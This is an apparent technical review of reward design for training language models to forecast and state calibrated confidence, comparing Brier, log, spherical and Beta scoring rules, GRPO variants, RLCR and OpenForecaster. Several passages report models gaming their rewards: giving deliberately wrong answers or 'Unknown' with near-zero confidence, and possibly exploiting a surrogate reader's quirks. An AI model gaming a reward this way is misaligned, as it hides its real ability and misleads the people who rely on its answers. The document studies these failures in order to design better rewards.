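The weight multiplies both the useful signal and the noise, so no rule makes a single question easier to learn from. But each update combines many questions, and under the log score a few surprising outcomes can dominate the update.

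### Five rewards, one model

Turtel and colleagues tested all five rules as rewards for gpt-oss-120b, keeping everything else fixed. They used 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions about news events, with deadlines 7 to 90 days ahead. Each run used GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation and made 200 updates, with 32 questions per update and eight rollouts per question. They scored five sampled forecasts for each test question, or 4,825 in total.

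| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

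Training mattered much more than the choice of rule. Every reward improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount, and four of the five trained models ended within about 0.003 of one another. Their order also changes with only one forecast per question, where Beta(2,8) has the best Brier score, log score and ECE.

Beta(8,8) is the clear exception. It barely improved calibration, and the model trained on it had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five trained models. This is probably because Beta(8,8) puts little weight on low probabilities, so correcting a low forecast barely changes the reward. Many good forecasts are low here, since more than 70% of the questions resolved No.

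The choice of reward also affected how much the models wrote, although none of the rewards depended on length. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much as the spherical one and forecast less accurately. Turtel and colleagues don't explain the differences in length, but they note that the runs therefore didn't use equal computing power.

They list other limits. They studied one model and one dataset, and trained with each reward only once in the main comparison. They used the same settings for every reward, although a learning rate that suits one may not suit another. How well Beta(2,8) performs may depend on how often events happen in the data, because it puts most of its weight on low probabilities. They conclude that no rule is best in general.

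### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters with similar Brier scores can make different kinds of error. To separate these errors, Turtel and colleagues used a method that two of them, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, had helped develop for human forecasters. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with an example in which a forecaster must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads.

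Suppose a forecaster must predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should say 0.25, for an expected Brier score of 0.188. One who sees the first toss says 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails, which improves the expected score to 0.125. This variation in the forecasts is *information*. If the forecaster instead sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first, the forecasts are still 0.5 or 0, equally often, but they are independent of the outcome, and the expected score worsens to 0.25. This variation is *noise*. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0.36 before seeing any toss. This error is *bias*, a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low.

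For real events, the method imagines a hidden quantity $Z^*$ that adds up everything relevant to the event, which happens if $Z^*$ is positive. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, $Z_0$. Both follow normal distributions, and $Z^*$ has a variance of 1. Then

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}[Z_0]-\mathbb{E}[Z^*],\quad \text{information}=\mathrm{Cov}(Z_0,Z^*),\quad \text{noise}=\mathrm{Var}(Z_0)-\mathrm{Cov}(Z_0,Z^*).$$

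The three can be estimated only by assuming that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew about them would correct for them, and their forecasts would look just like those of unbiased, noise-free forecasters with less information. BINtools, the software for the method, converts each estimate into a share of the comparison group's Brier score. For the five rewards, the shares of the untrained model's score that training removed are as follows, with negative numbers meaning that training made things worse:

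| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

Most of the gain came from reducing bias for every reward except Beta(8,8), where bias and information contributed equally. After training, the models gave many more low probabilities, which suggests that the untrained model overestimated how often things happen. A simple statistical correction could have removed much of this bias but could not have added information. The information gain improved the Brier score by at most 0.007.

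The Brier reward added the most information, and the log reward removed the most noise. This was true whether Turtel and colleagues used one forecast per question, the median of five or all five. With one forecast per question, the spherical reward also removed some noise. The two models that gained the most information also wrote the most. Longer reasoning may have helped them use the evidence, but five runs are too few to tell.

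### Brier or log?

Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each. Averaged over the seeds, the two rewards had almost the same Brier score (0.165 for log and 0.166 for Brier) and the same AUC (0.740), so the Brier reward's earlier lead in AUC disappeared. The log reward was still better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.043 compared with 0.066. But its three runs ranged from 0.031 to 0.063, and the worst was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

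The Brier reward still gave more information than the log reward, but also more noise and bias, each with an estimated probability above 99.9%. That figure describes these six models, not the chance that a new pair of runs would show the same pattern. The equal AUCs are consistent with these differences, because extra information helps a model rank events and extra noise hurts.

The distinction matters if users average several forecasts. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. A noisier model with more information should therefore gain more from averaging. In the main comparison, taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score by 0.004 and the log-trained model's by 0.003. This slightly favours the Brier reward for combined forecasts and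 the log reward for single ones.

Other experiments slightly favor the Brier reward. Ye and colleagues trained two versions without the division, and the one with the Brier reward finished slightly ahead, even on the log score. But over half of its lead on the log score comes from the other version giving ten more unusable answers, and they ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence that the Brier reward is better.

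Mantic found training less stable with the log score than with the Brier score. In its post for Thinking Machines, it suggests that the Brier score's limited range makes the gradient less noisy. This fits the variances above, but Mantic gives no results for the log version.

Turtel and colleagues had no such trouble with the same model, or with a different one in *Future-as-Label*. In both studies they clipped forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, whereas Mantic doesn't mention a limit. If every scenario that Mantic's model describes puts the event well after the deadline, the calculated probability can also be far smaller than a number the model would normally write. A forecast of one in a million for an event that happens has a log penalty of 13.8, twice the maximum with clipping, but a Brier penalty of only 1.

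The two findings are therefore compatible if the log score is stable only when something keeps forecasts away from 0 and 1. Mantic could test this by repeating its log run with the same limits. If training were still unstable, Mantic could next try a lower learning rate, since a rate that works for the Brier score may be too high for the log score's larger updates.

A limited range matters more when a model also chooses the answer that it is judged on. Damani and colleagues add a Brier penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and the penalty is never large enough to make a wrong answer worthwhile. Tan and colleagues calculate that if the log score replaces the Brier penalty, a model with less than a 65% chance of being right does better to give a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence. In their experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the log score got almost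 every problem wrong on a set of mathematics questions. With the Brier penalty, it got between 38% and 51% right, depending on the difficulty. Doubling the Brier penalty made it fail as badly as the log score had, so the failure depends on the size of the penalty compared with the reward for being right. A model forecasting resolved questions can't exploit the reward this way, because it doesn't control the outcome.

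## What does it mean to over-exploit a supervised forecaster?

A model over-exploits a supervised forecaster when it raises its reward by relying on the forecaster's predictions or errors rather than on better evidence and reasoning. Ye and colleagues note that a forecasting score can improve because the model finds more relevant information or because it turns the information it has into better probabilities. A model can therefore raise its reward without learning anything new about the event, even though it can't change the outcome of a resolved question.

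This risk has no established name. The closest term is what Lee and colleagues call the "simple reward structure problem". A model rarely solves a hard mathematics problem without working it out, but a forecaster that answers 95% earns a high reward whenever the event happens, even if no research supports that confidence. They argue that this gives the model little incentive to search and reason better. Under a proper scoring rule, unsupported confidence lowers the reward on average, so the argument applies mainly when there are too few questions for luck to average out.

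In training, a supervised forecaster can serve as the starting model, the part of the model that turns reasoning into a forecast, or a judge that supplies the reward.

### A starting model that keeps giving the same forecast

A language model is already a kind of supervised forecaster before it sees any forecasting questions, because its original training maximised the log-likelihood of ordinary text. Policy-gradient training can only choose among the rollouts that this starting model produces. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, so if every rollout gives the same forecast, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, whatever the outcome. Suppose the model always forecasts 0.3 for a type of event with a probability of 0.7. Its expected Brier score is 0.16 worse than it could be, but policy-gradient training never corrects the forecast. Supervised training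 would, because its gradient doesn't depend on comparing rollouts.

Near-agreement slows learning too. If the event doesn't happen, rollouts of 0.30 and 0.32 have advantages of about +0.006 and −0.006, while rollouts of 0.1 and 0.5 have +0.12 and −0.12. The second pair produces an update about twenty times as strong. (Dividing by the standard deviation would even this out, but at the cost of overconfidence, and it can't help when the forecasts are identical.)

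The same limit applies to ways of gathering evidence. Suppose the starting model looks up runoff polls in one rollout out of 50. With eight rollouts per question, about 15% of questions will have at least one rollout that uses the polls, so training has some chance to reinforce the habit. If training on other questions first strengthens the model's usual approach until only one rollout in 500 uses the polls, that share drops below 2%, and the model may not learn the habit even if it is useful.

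### How rewarding correct answers rewards agreement

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, derived a formula for this narrowing in mathematics, where each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Fan treats the model's sampled answers as a forecast of the right answer. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and let $a^*$ be the right answer. The chance that a single sample is right, called pass@1, is then $q(a^*)$. Fan subtracts the original Brier score from 1, so that higher is better:

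$$\text{Brier}=1-\Big[(1-q(a^*))^2+\sum_{a\neq a^*}q(a)^2\Big]=2q(a^*)-\sum_a q(a)^2 .$$

Rearranging gives

$$\text{pass@1}=\tfrac12\,\text{Brier}+\tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2 .$$

The sum on the right is the chance that two independent samples agree. It grows as the model becomes more consistent, even if its most frequent answer is wrong. Fan calls this half of the formula the sharpening term.

Suppose the model can't tell the problems in some group apart, and that answer A is right for 70% of them and B for the rest. If it answers A 70% of the time and B otherwise, the Brier half and the sharpening half of the formula each contribute 0.29 on average, so pass@1 is 0.58. If it always answers A, the Brier half falls to 0.20 but the sharpening half rises to 0.50, so pass@1 is 0.70. Training therefore teaches the model to stop answering B, even though B is right for 30% of the problems. A model that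 answers forecasting questions by sampling Yes or No has the same incentive to claim certainty.

Fan then measured what standard GRPO changes. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained for 150 steps, each with 32 problems and eight rollouts per problem. On the 500 test problems of MATH-500, its pass@1 rose from 38.8% to 51.4%. The chance that at least one of 16 samples is right, called pass@16, stayed at 83.6%. On a harder set of competition problems, pass@16 fell from 56.7% to 53.7%. Fan splits the errors on MATH-500 by what would have fixed them:

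| Type of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by less random sampling | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Fixed by a majority vote of 16 samples | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Right answer among the 16, but outvoted | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| Right answer not among the 16 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| All errors | 61.2% | 48.6% |

The whole gain came from errors that the untrained model could have avoided by sampling more cautiously or taking a vote. The 1.2-point rise in outvoted answers is only about six problems, so it could be chance. Fan's other models improved for even less interesting reasons. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 9% to 63% in 25 steps, mainly because it stopped repeating the problem in a loop. The models were small and the runs were short, so these results don't rule out that longer training could teach a model new methods.

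A forecaster rewarded with a proper score for its written probability doesn't have this fault, because agreement isn't rewarded. Its rollouts still converge on one forecast, since writing the best number every time has the highest expected reward. They should eventually converge, but they may do so before the model has found the best evidence. Forecasting experiments offer only indirect evidence of such early convergence. When Turtel and colleagues compared scoring rules, most of the improvement came from less bias, not from better information.

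### Fan's remedy

Fan proposes removing the sharpening term for most of training, with a method called Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO). From each rollout's reward, it subtracts the share of the other rollouts that gave the same answer. This is almost the same reward as the one Antunes and colleagues describe for routine decisions, except that it estimates the model's probabilities by counting answers. For a group of $G$ rollouts, the advantage is

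$$A_i=\frac{G}{G-1}(r_i-\bar r)-\frac{G}{G-2}(s_i-\bar s),$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, $s_i$ is the share of the other rollouts that agree with rollout $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\bar s$ are the group means. The two fractions differ because each rollout also affects the shares of the others. Simply subtracting the group mean would leave some of the sharpening term in place, with a weight of 1/7 for eight rollouts.

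Suppose that five of eight rollouts give the wrong answer A, two give the right answer B, and one gives a different wrong answer, C. Without dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives both wrong answers an advantage of −0.25. PSPO gives A −0.52, B +1.19 and C +0.24, so it makes the common mistake less likely and the rare one more likely, which keeps alternatives available. If all eight rollouts are wrong but differ, PSPO still makes the most common answer less likely, whereas GRPO's advantages are all zero. If all eight agree, PSPO's advantages are zero as well.

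In the last fifth of training, PSPO gradually restores the sharpening term, so that the model again concentrates on its best answer. Fan tested the method only in simulations, with a simple statistical model choosing among five answers. In one simulation, the model learned to tell problems apart ten times more slowly than it learned which answers were generally common:

| Method | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, most probable answer | pass@16 |
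|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.1% | 78.7% | 86.6% |
| PSPO without the last stage | 77.9% | 82.1% | 97.8% |
| Full PSPO | 78.8% | 80.8% | 95.8% |

GRPO settled on the common answers before the model had learned to recognise the exceptions. When the model learned the common answers and the exceptions equally fast, PSPO still had a higher pass@16, but GRPO was slightly more accurate on a single sample (81.5% against 80.7%). The case for PSPO therefore depends on whether large language models learn useful distinctions more slowly than they concentrate probability on common answers. Fan built that difference in speed into the simulation and is still testing the method on large models.

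### A supervised term that does the work alone

The second role arises when the forecast is the probability of an answer token. The gradient then has a policy-gradient term for the reasoning and a supervised term for the answer, and the supervised term can raise the score by itself. Suppose that 27% of events happen and the model initially gives every event a 50% probability. If it learns to give them all 27% instead, its average log score improves from −0.69 to −0.58 with no change in the reasoning.

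The supervised term can also reduce the policy gradient to zero. If the early reasoning is poor, the answer part scores best by ignoring it. Once the forecast is the same whatever the reasoning, all reasoning gets the same reward, and the model can no longer learn which reasoning is better.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models with this two-term gradient on mathematics problems with short answers, and on proofs and other long texts. They compared it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and with supervised training without reasoning. The table gives their results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the reference answer. A model that gave each token of the answer a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

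| Task and training | Accuracy | Perplexity | Reasoning, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, 1-or-0 reward | 42.7% | 13.9 | 321 |
| Short answers, log-likelihood reward | 43.3% | 2.2 | 299 |
| Short answers, supervised | 14.4% | 2.6 | 5 |
| Proofs, untrained | – | 3.62 | 474 |
| Proofs, log-likelihood reward | – | 3.04 | 9 |
| Proofs, supervised | – | 3.04 | 5 |

The worry was unfounded for short answers. The reasoning got shorter early in training but recovered, and the model was three times as accurate as the supervised one. It also predicted the answers far better than the model trained with the 1-or-0 reward, which was often confidently wrong.

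Those accuracies are for answers written by always picking the most probable token. When the models sampled tokens instead, accuracy fell to 34.7% for the model trained on log-likelihood, but only to 41.4% for the one trained on the 1-or-0 reward. This fits Fan's analysis that the 1-or-0 reward had concentrated the answers, while the log-likelihood reward had left some probability on alternatives.

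On proofs, the reasoning almost disappeared, and the model did no better than the supervised one. This looks like over-exploitation, but the supervised term was probably not the only cause. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to come with a higher probability for the reference answer, so the policy gradient also pushed towards shorter reasoning. To test whether the supervised term was outweighing the rest of the objective, Kwiatkowski and colleagues first fitted the answers to the untrained model's reasoning, leaving the reasoning unchanged. In later training the reasoning stabilised at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still only matched supervised training.

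More training might have helped. They note that Tang and colleagues eventually beat supervised training on long answers after training about ten times as long. The supervised gain may come first and better reasoning much later. If so, a run that stopped early would look like supervised training with some unused reasoning added.

A likelihood reward can also work with no supervised term. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) treats the log-likelihood of the right answer as a fixed reward, so no gradient flows through it into the answer. On four general-knowledge benchmarks, average accuracy was 36.4% with this reward, 34.6% with the 1-or-0 reward and 31.2% before training. On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, the two rewards tied at 31.5%.

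Forecasting falls between short answers and proofs. Its answers are short, but a model can score fairly well by giving the base rate without any reasoning. A model is therefore more likely to give a fitted answer in forecasting than in mathematics, where skipping the reasoning usually fails. Most forecasting projects avoid this form of the problem by having the model write its probability as text and training it only by policy gradient.

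### A trained reader as the judge

In the third role, a supervised forecaster produces the probability that the scoring rule grades. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to write paragraphs with honest statements of confidence, such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A paragraph has no single probability to score, so they scored a reader's forecast. Given a question, the reader uses only the paragraph, not background knowledge, to assign probabilities to the possible answers. The writer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the right answer.

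Band and colleagues trained a surrogate reader because asking people or a large commercial model to read every paragraph during training would have cost too much. One small model lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and another assigns each a probability. Both learned by imitating the forecasts of Claude, a commercial model, so the surrogate is a supervised forecaster fitted to another forecaster's judgements instead of to outcomes.

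The writer, Llama 2 7B, wrote eight paragraphs on each topic, and Claude combined them into a summary that stated a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared. The model first learned to imitate these summaries, then trained for 1,500 steps of PPO with the surrogate's reward on questions from the TriviaQA dataset.

The writer has no access to the right answer, so it can gain only from surrogate errors that help whichever answer turns out right. The surrogate allows one such error because it judges each answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to one. A paragraph that led it to give 90% to each of two rival answers would receive a reward of −0.11 if either were right, while an honest 50% for each would receive −0.69. Band and colleagues therefore subtracted five times the gap between the total probability and one, which lowers the misleading paragraph's reward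 to −4.11. They prove that any multiplier above one makes the reward strictly proper again.

They also added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the writer moves away from its pre-PPO version. To choose the final version, they took the five checkpoints with the highest surrogate reward and kept the one with the lowest ECE when Claude was the reader. Here the ECE compares the reader's confidence in the most probable answer with how often that answer is right.

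| Writer | Accuracy, Claude reading | ECE, Claude reading | Accuracy, people reading | ECE, people reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correct facts | 63.3% | 0.367 | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Imitation only | 61.0% | 0.166 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Imitation, then surrogate's reward | 64.7% | 0.108 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The comparison between the last two writers is the most informative, because the first writer had no training in stating its confidence. Training with the surrogate's reward improved calibration for Claude and for human readers, neither of whom took part in the PPO training. If the writer had mainly learned to exploit quirks of the surrogate, its gain should have shrunk or disappeared with other readers. The gain was smaller on biographies, a task absent from training, where ECE fell from 0.301 to 0.266. It is unclear how much each safeguard contributed.

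*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) looks for such exploits before any reinforcement learning begins. In an experiment, a model reads part of a scientific paper and predicts the rest of an equation. The score is how much the prediction raises the probability that a separate language model, the scorer, assigns to the true text. This score could serve as a reward, but a prediction might raise it just by reminding the scorer of the paper's notation.

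Ranard therefore compared each prediction with an equally long piece of the preceding text. On 1,363 equations from 138 papers, predictions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano all helped more than the preceding text did. In a harder test, Ranard first trained the scorer on such passages to adapt it to their style. GPT-5.5's predictions still helped more than the preceding text, but GPT-5.4 nano's did not. A weak model's score may thus reflect little more than familiar notation, and training on that score could teach the model to supply more of that notation.

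### What the KL penalty costs

With a KL penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[R(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Band and colleagues used 0.1. The best policy gives each rollout a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\bar R(\tau)/\beta}$, where $\bar R(\tau)$ is its expected reward. A rollout that was rare at the start therefore stays rare unless its reward is higher by a good deal more than $\beta$.

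Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and the starting model writes 0.5 in 90% of its rollouts and 0.7 in the other 10%. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.7 scores only 0.04 better on average than a forecast of 0.5. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy writes 0.7 just 14% of the time. Under the log score, the difference is 0.08 and the best policy writes 0.7 20% of the time. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.001 makes a forecast of 0.7 almost certain under either score. The same penalty has a different effect under each scoring rule, and one that works well for a trained reader can prevent a forecaster from correcting its probabilities.

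The penalty stops a writer from drifting towards text that fools the reader, but it encourages another form of over-exploitation by keeping the model close to the forecasts and research habits it started with. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they strengthened the penalty to preserve reasoning on long answers. The reasoning stayed longer, but the probability of the reference answer fell.

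Training on real outcomes removes the main reason for the KL penalty. Turtel and colleagues, who left it out, point out that their rewards depend on whether the event happened, which the model's wording can't change, and not on a learned approximation of what they want. Training against a model judge, however, needs a KL penalty or some other protection.

### When leaning on a good forecaster does no harm

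People who want a probability usually care whether it is accurate, not whether the model worked it out itself. In the Polymarket study, a model that copied the market price would have served users better than the best trained model did. Correcting an existing forecaster's bias is also an improvement, even if it adds no information.

The Brier score gives a way to measure what is lost. Let $f$ be the forecast of a supervised forecaster that is calibrated on the evidence it has, and let $g$ be the best forecast after further research. The expected improvement from the research is

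$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-f)^2\big].$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.3 for a group of elections, but the polls would show that half of them have a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.5. Reading the polls improves the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. If there is no further information to find, $g$ equals $f$ and relying on the forecaster does not worsen the expected score.

The argument assumes that $f$ is calibrated. If it isn't, a model that copies $f$ also copies its errors, which was the weakness of Levy's training on market prices. If $f$ also supplies the reward, the outcome never corrects those errors. Copying is also less useful when someone combines several forecasts, because a copy of one of them adds no information.

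## What makes the model look for better evidence and reasoning?

Looking for evidence can make a model's forecasts worse before it makes them better. Suppose that 30% of the events in a group happen. Good evidence would show that a third of the group's events have a probability of 0.7 and the rest 0.1, which still averages 0.3.

| What the model does | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ignores the evidence and always forecasts 0.3 | 0.21 |
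| Uses relevant evidence to forecast 0.7 or 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Makes the same moves on irrelevant evidence | 0.29 |

The second score is one third of 0.21 plus two thirds of 0.09. In the last row the same variation is pure noise, so it worsens the score by 0.08 instead of improving it by 0.08.

An inexperienced searcher will find a mixture. Suppose that a share $s$ of what it reads is relevant, that it can't tell which, and that it moves its forecast a fraction $m$ of the way from 0.3 to 0.7 or 0.1. Its expected Brier score is then

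$$0.21-0.08\,m\,(2s-m).$$

If only a quarter of the evidence is relevant, moving all the way gives a score of 0.25, worse than forecasting the base rate. Moving a quarter of the way gives the best score, 0.205. Under a policy gradient, this model will therefore first learn to stay close to 0.3. That weakens the reward for searching better, because finding more relevant evidence improves the score only in proportion to $m$. The model has to improve its searching and its use of evidence together, starting from a point where improving either one alone helps the score only a little.

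### Questions without a list of answers

Some questions also require the model to come up with the possible answers itself. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* gives the example of who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model names one person and states its confidence in that answer. A correct answer to such a question is better evidence of good reasoning than a correct answer to a yes-or-no question, because a careless guess is rarely right here but is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question.

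However, the model again chooses the answer it is judged on, so a proper scoring rule applied only to its confidence would reward deliberately wrong answers given with 0% confidence.

Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $p$ be the stated confidence, and let $q$ be the true chance that the answer is right. We can add a bonus $\lambda$ for being right:

$$R=\lambda c-(p-c)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=\lambda q-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2 .$$

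Whatever the bonus, the best confidence is the honest one, $p=q$. The expected reward is then $(\lambda-1)q+q^2$.

| Chance of being right | No bonus | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 1.19 |

Without a bonus for correct answers, an answer that is certainly wrong scores better than one with a 30% or even a 70% chance of being right. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with this reward, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell from 63% to zero.

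Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), sets $\lambda$ to 1. They prove that the expected reward for any answer is highest when the confidence equals the chance of being right, and that among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. The first result holds for any proper score. The second also requires the bonus to be at least as large as the most by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same confidence. For the Brier score, this excess is $(1-p)^2-p^2=1-2p$, which is at most 1. For the log score it has no limit, so no fixed bonus is enough.

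Damani and colleagues checked the condition with a toy task in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next one. With the log score, the model learned to decline almost every time. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. On a realistic set of factual questions, the model trained with the log score did not learn to decline in this way, even though the reward allowed it. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the model trained with the Brier score.

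Those factual questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of them and often removed one or both of the needed paragraphs, so that the training data would include questions the model couldn't answer. They trained a second model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths |
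|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues also fitted a second model, a classifier, by log-likelihood to predict whether each answer was right. Its calibration was nearly as good as RLCR's on HotpotQA and equally good on mathematics, where it was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. So calibrating confidence on familiar questions did not require a policy gradient, though RLCR does it with one model instead of two.

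RLCR models also write an analysis of what could be wrong with their answer. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip this analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and the text became less than half as long. Adding such an analysis to the model trained only on correctness lowered its ECE just slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the instruction to reflect.

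### Why a safe answer can win

RLCR uses the smallest bonus that satisfies the theorem, so on hard questions a right answer earns little more than a wrong one. With a bonus of $\lambda$, the difference between a right and a wrong answer given with the same confidence $p$ is $\lambda-1+2p$. At 10% confidence, this is 0.2 when $\lambda$ is 1, as in RLCR, and 1.2 when $\lambda$ is 2.

Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence always earns 0. When $\lambda$ is 1, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence, but −0.03 if it states 30%, as a model still in training may do. At this $\lambda$, guessing beats "Unknown" only if the stated confidence is less than twice the true chance. A model more overconfident than that learns to stop guessing, and then few of its rollouts contain a guess that training could reinforce. When $\lambda$ is 2, the same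 guess at 30% confidence earns 0.07 on average, so training still favors guessing over "Unknown".

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tests this by comparing three rewards for training OpenForecaster, a model for open-ended forecasting. The paper uses "Brier score" to mean RLCR's whole reward, so its "Brier only" version has $\lambda=1$ and its "accuracy + Brier" version has $\lambda=2$. The third version rewards accuracy alone.

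Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration so badly that the model scored below 0 on RLCR's measure, worse than answering "Unknown" every time. With $\lambda=1$, the model became more accurate but answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. With $\lambda=2$, it did so in only about 4% of cases. The $\lambda=2$ model was also the most accurate of the three and matched the $\lambda=1$ model on RLCR's measure.

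This supports the explanation that a small bonus discourages exploration, but the comparison used only 207 validation questions. Some of the gain in accuracy must also come from giving an answer instead of "Unknown", which is never right. The model was given its news passages, so it could explore different answers and arguments but couldn't look for new evidence.

### OpenForecaster's questions and results

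The training questions came from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote three questions per article, and a second rejected those that were unclear, not about the future, or unsupported by the article. More than 40% of the questions it kept contained their own answer, so it rewrote or discarded these. About 52,000 of the original 745,000 questions passed all the filters.

The filtering was essential. *Curating the Future* (2026), a later version of the same work, explains that unfiltered questions made the models worse by teaching them shortcuts. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions also gave better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

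The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, is Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO without standard-deviation normalisation. Each prompt contained up to five news passages, all published at least a month before the question resolved. In an earlier test, training on open-ended questions alone had not improved forecasts on yes-or-no questions, so the final training also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with a plain Brier reward.

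OpenForecaster-8B scored better on RLCR's measure than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times as large, on 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025. The questions came from news outlets absent from the training data. OpenForecaster-8B named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B but less often than several other large models. On 86 questions from FutureX, a benchmark of upcoming events, it was the most accurate model in the comparison. GPT-OSS-120B was still clearly better on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training also made the model's forecasts on long-term questions more consistent with one another, for example when it forecast two events separately and then together.

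In one published example, the question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. The answer was India. Before training, the model read about a 25% tariff on Samsung phones and answered South Korea with 85% confidence. After 400 training steps it was still wrong, but its confidence had fallen to 60%, which halved its penalty from 0.72 to 0.36.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

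Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that adding a calibration term to the reward has a drawback. They claim to prove that when a model is overconfident, the gradient that improves accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration. Their remedy, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness and the confidence only for calibration.

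RLCR's theorem doesn't rule out such a conflict. It shows that both goals share the same best answer and confidence, but two gradients can still point in opposing directions on the way there. The weakness is in the proof of the conflict. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy on a question and $C$ its average confidence, and measure miscalibration by $(C-A)^2$. The direction that reduces it is

$$-\nabla (C-A)^2=-2(C-A)\,(\nabla C-\nabla A).$$

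An overconfident model can close the gap by lowering its confidence $C$ or raising its accuracy $A$. Ma and colleagues' proof omits $\nabla A$, as if accuracy were fixed, so only lower confidence counts as an improvement.

Including the missing term reverses the result for this measure. Suppose half of the model's answers are right, and its confidence averages 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. In the setting of the proof, a small step towards right answers raises confidence by only a tenth as much as it raises accuracy, because the two averages differ by 0.1, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks. Since the averages can't differ by more than 1, confidence can never rise faster than accuracy, and the two goals don't conflict.

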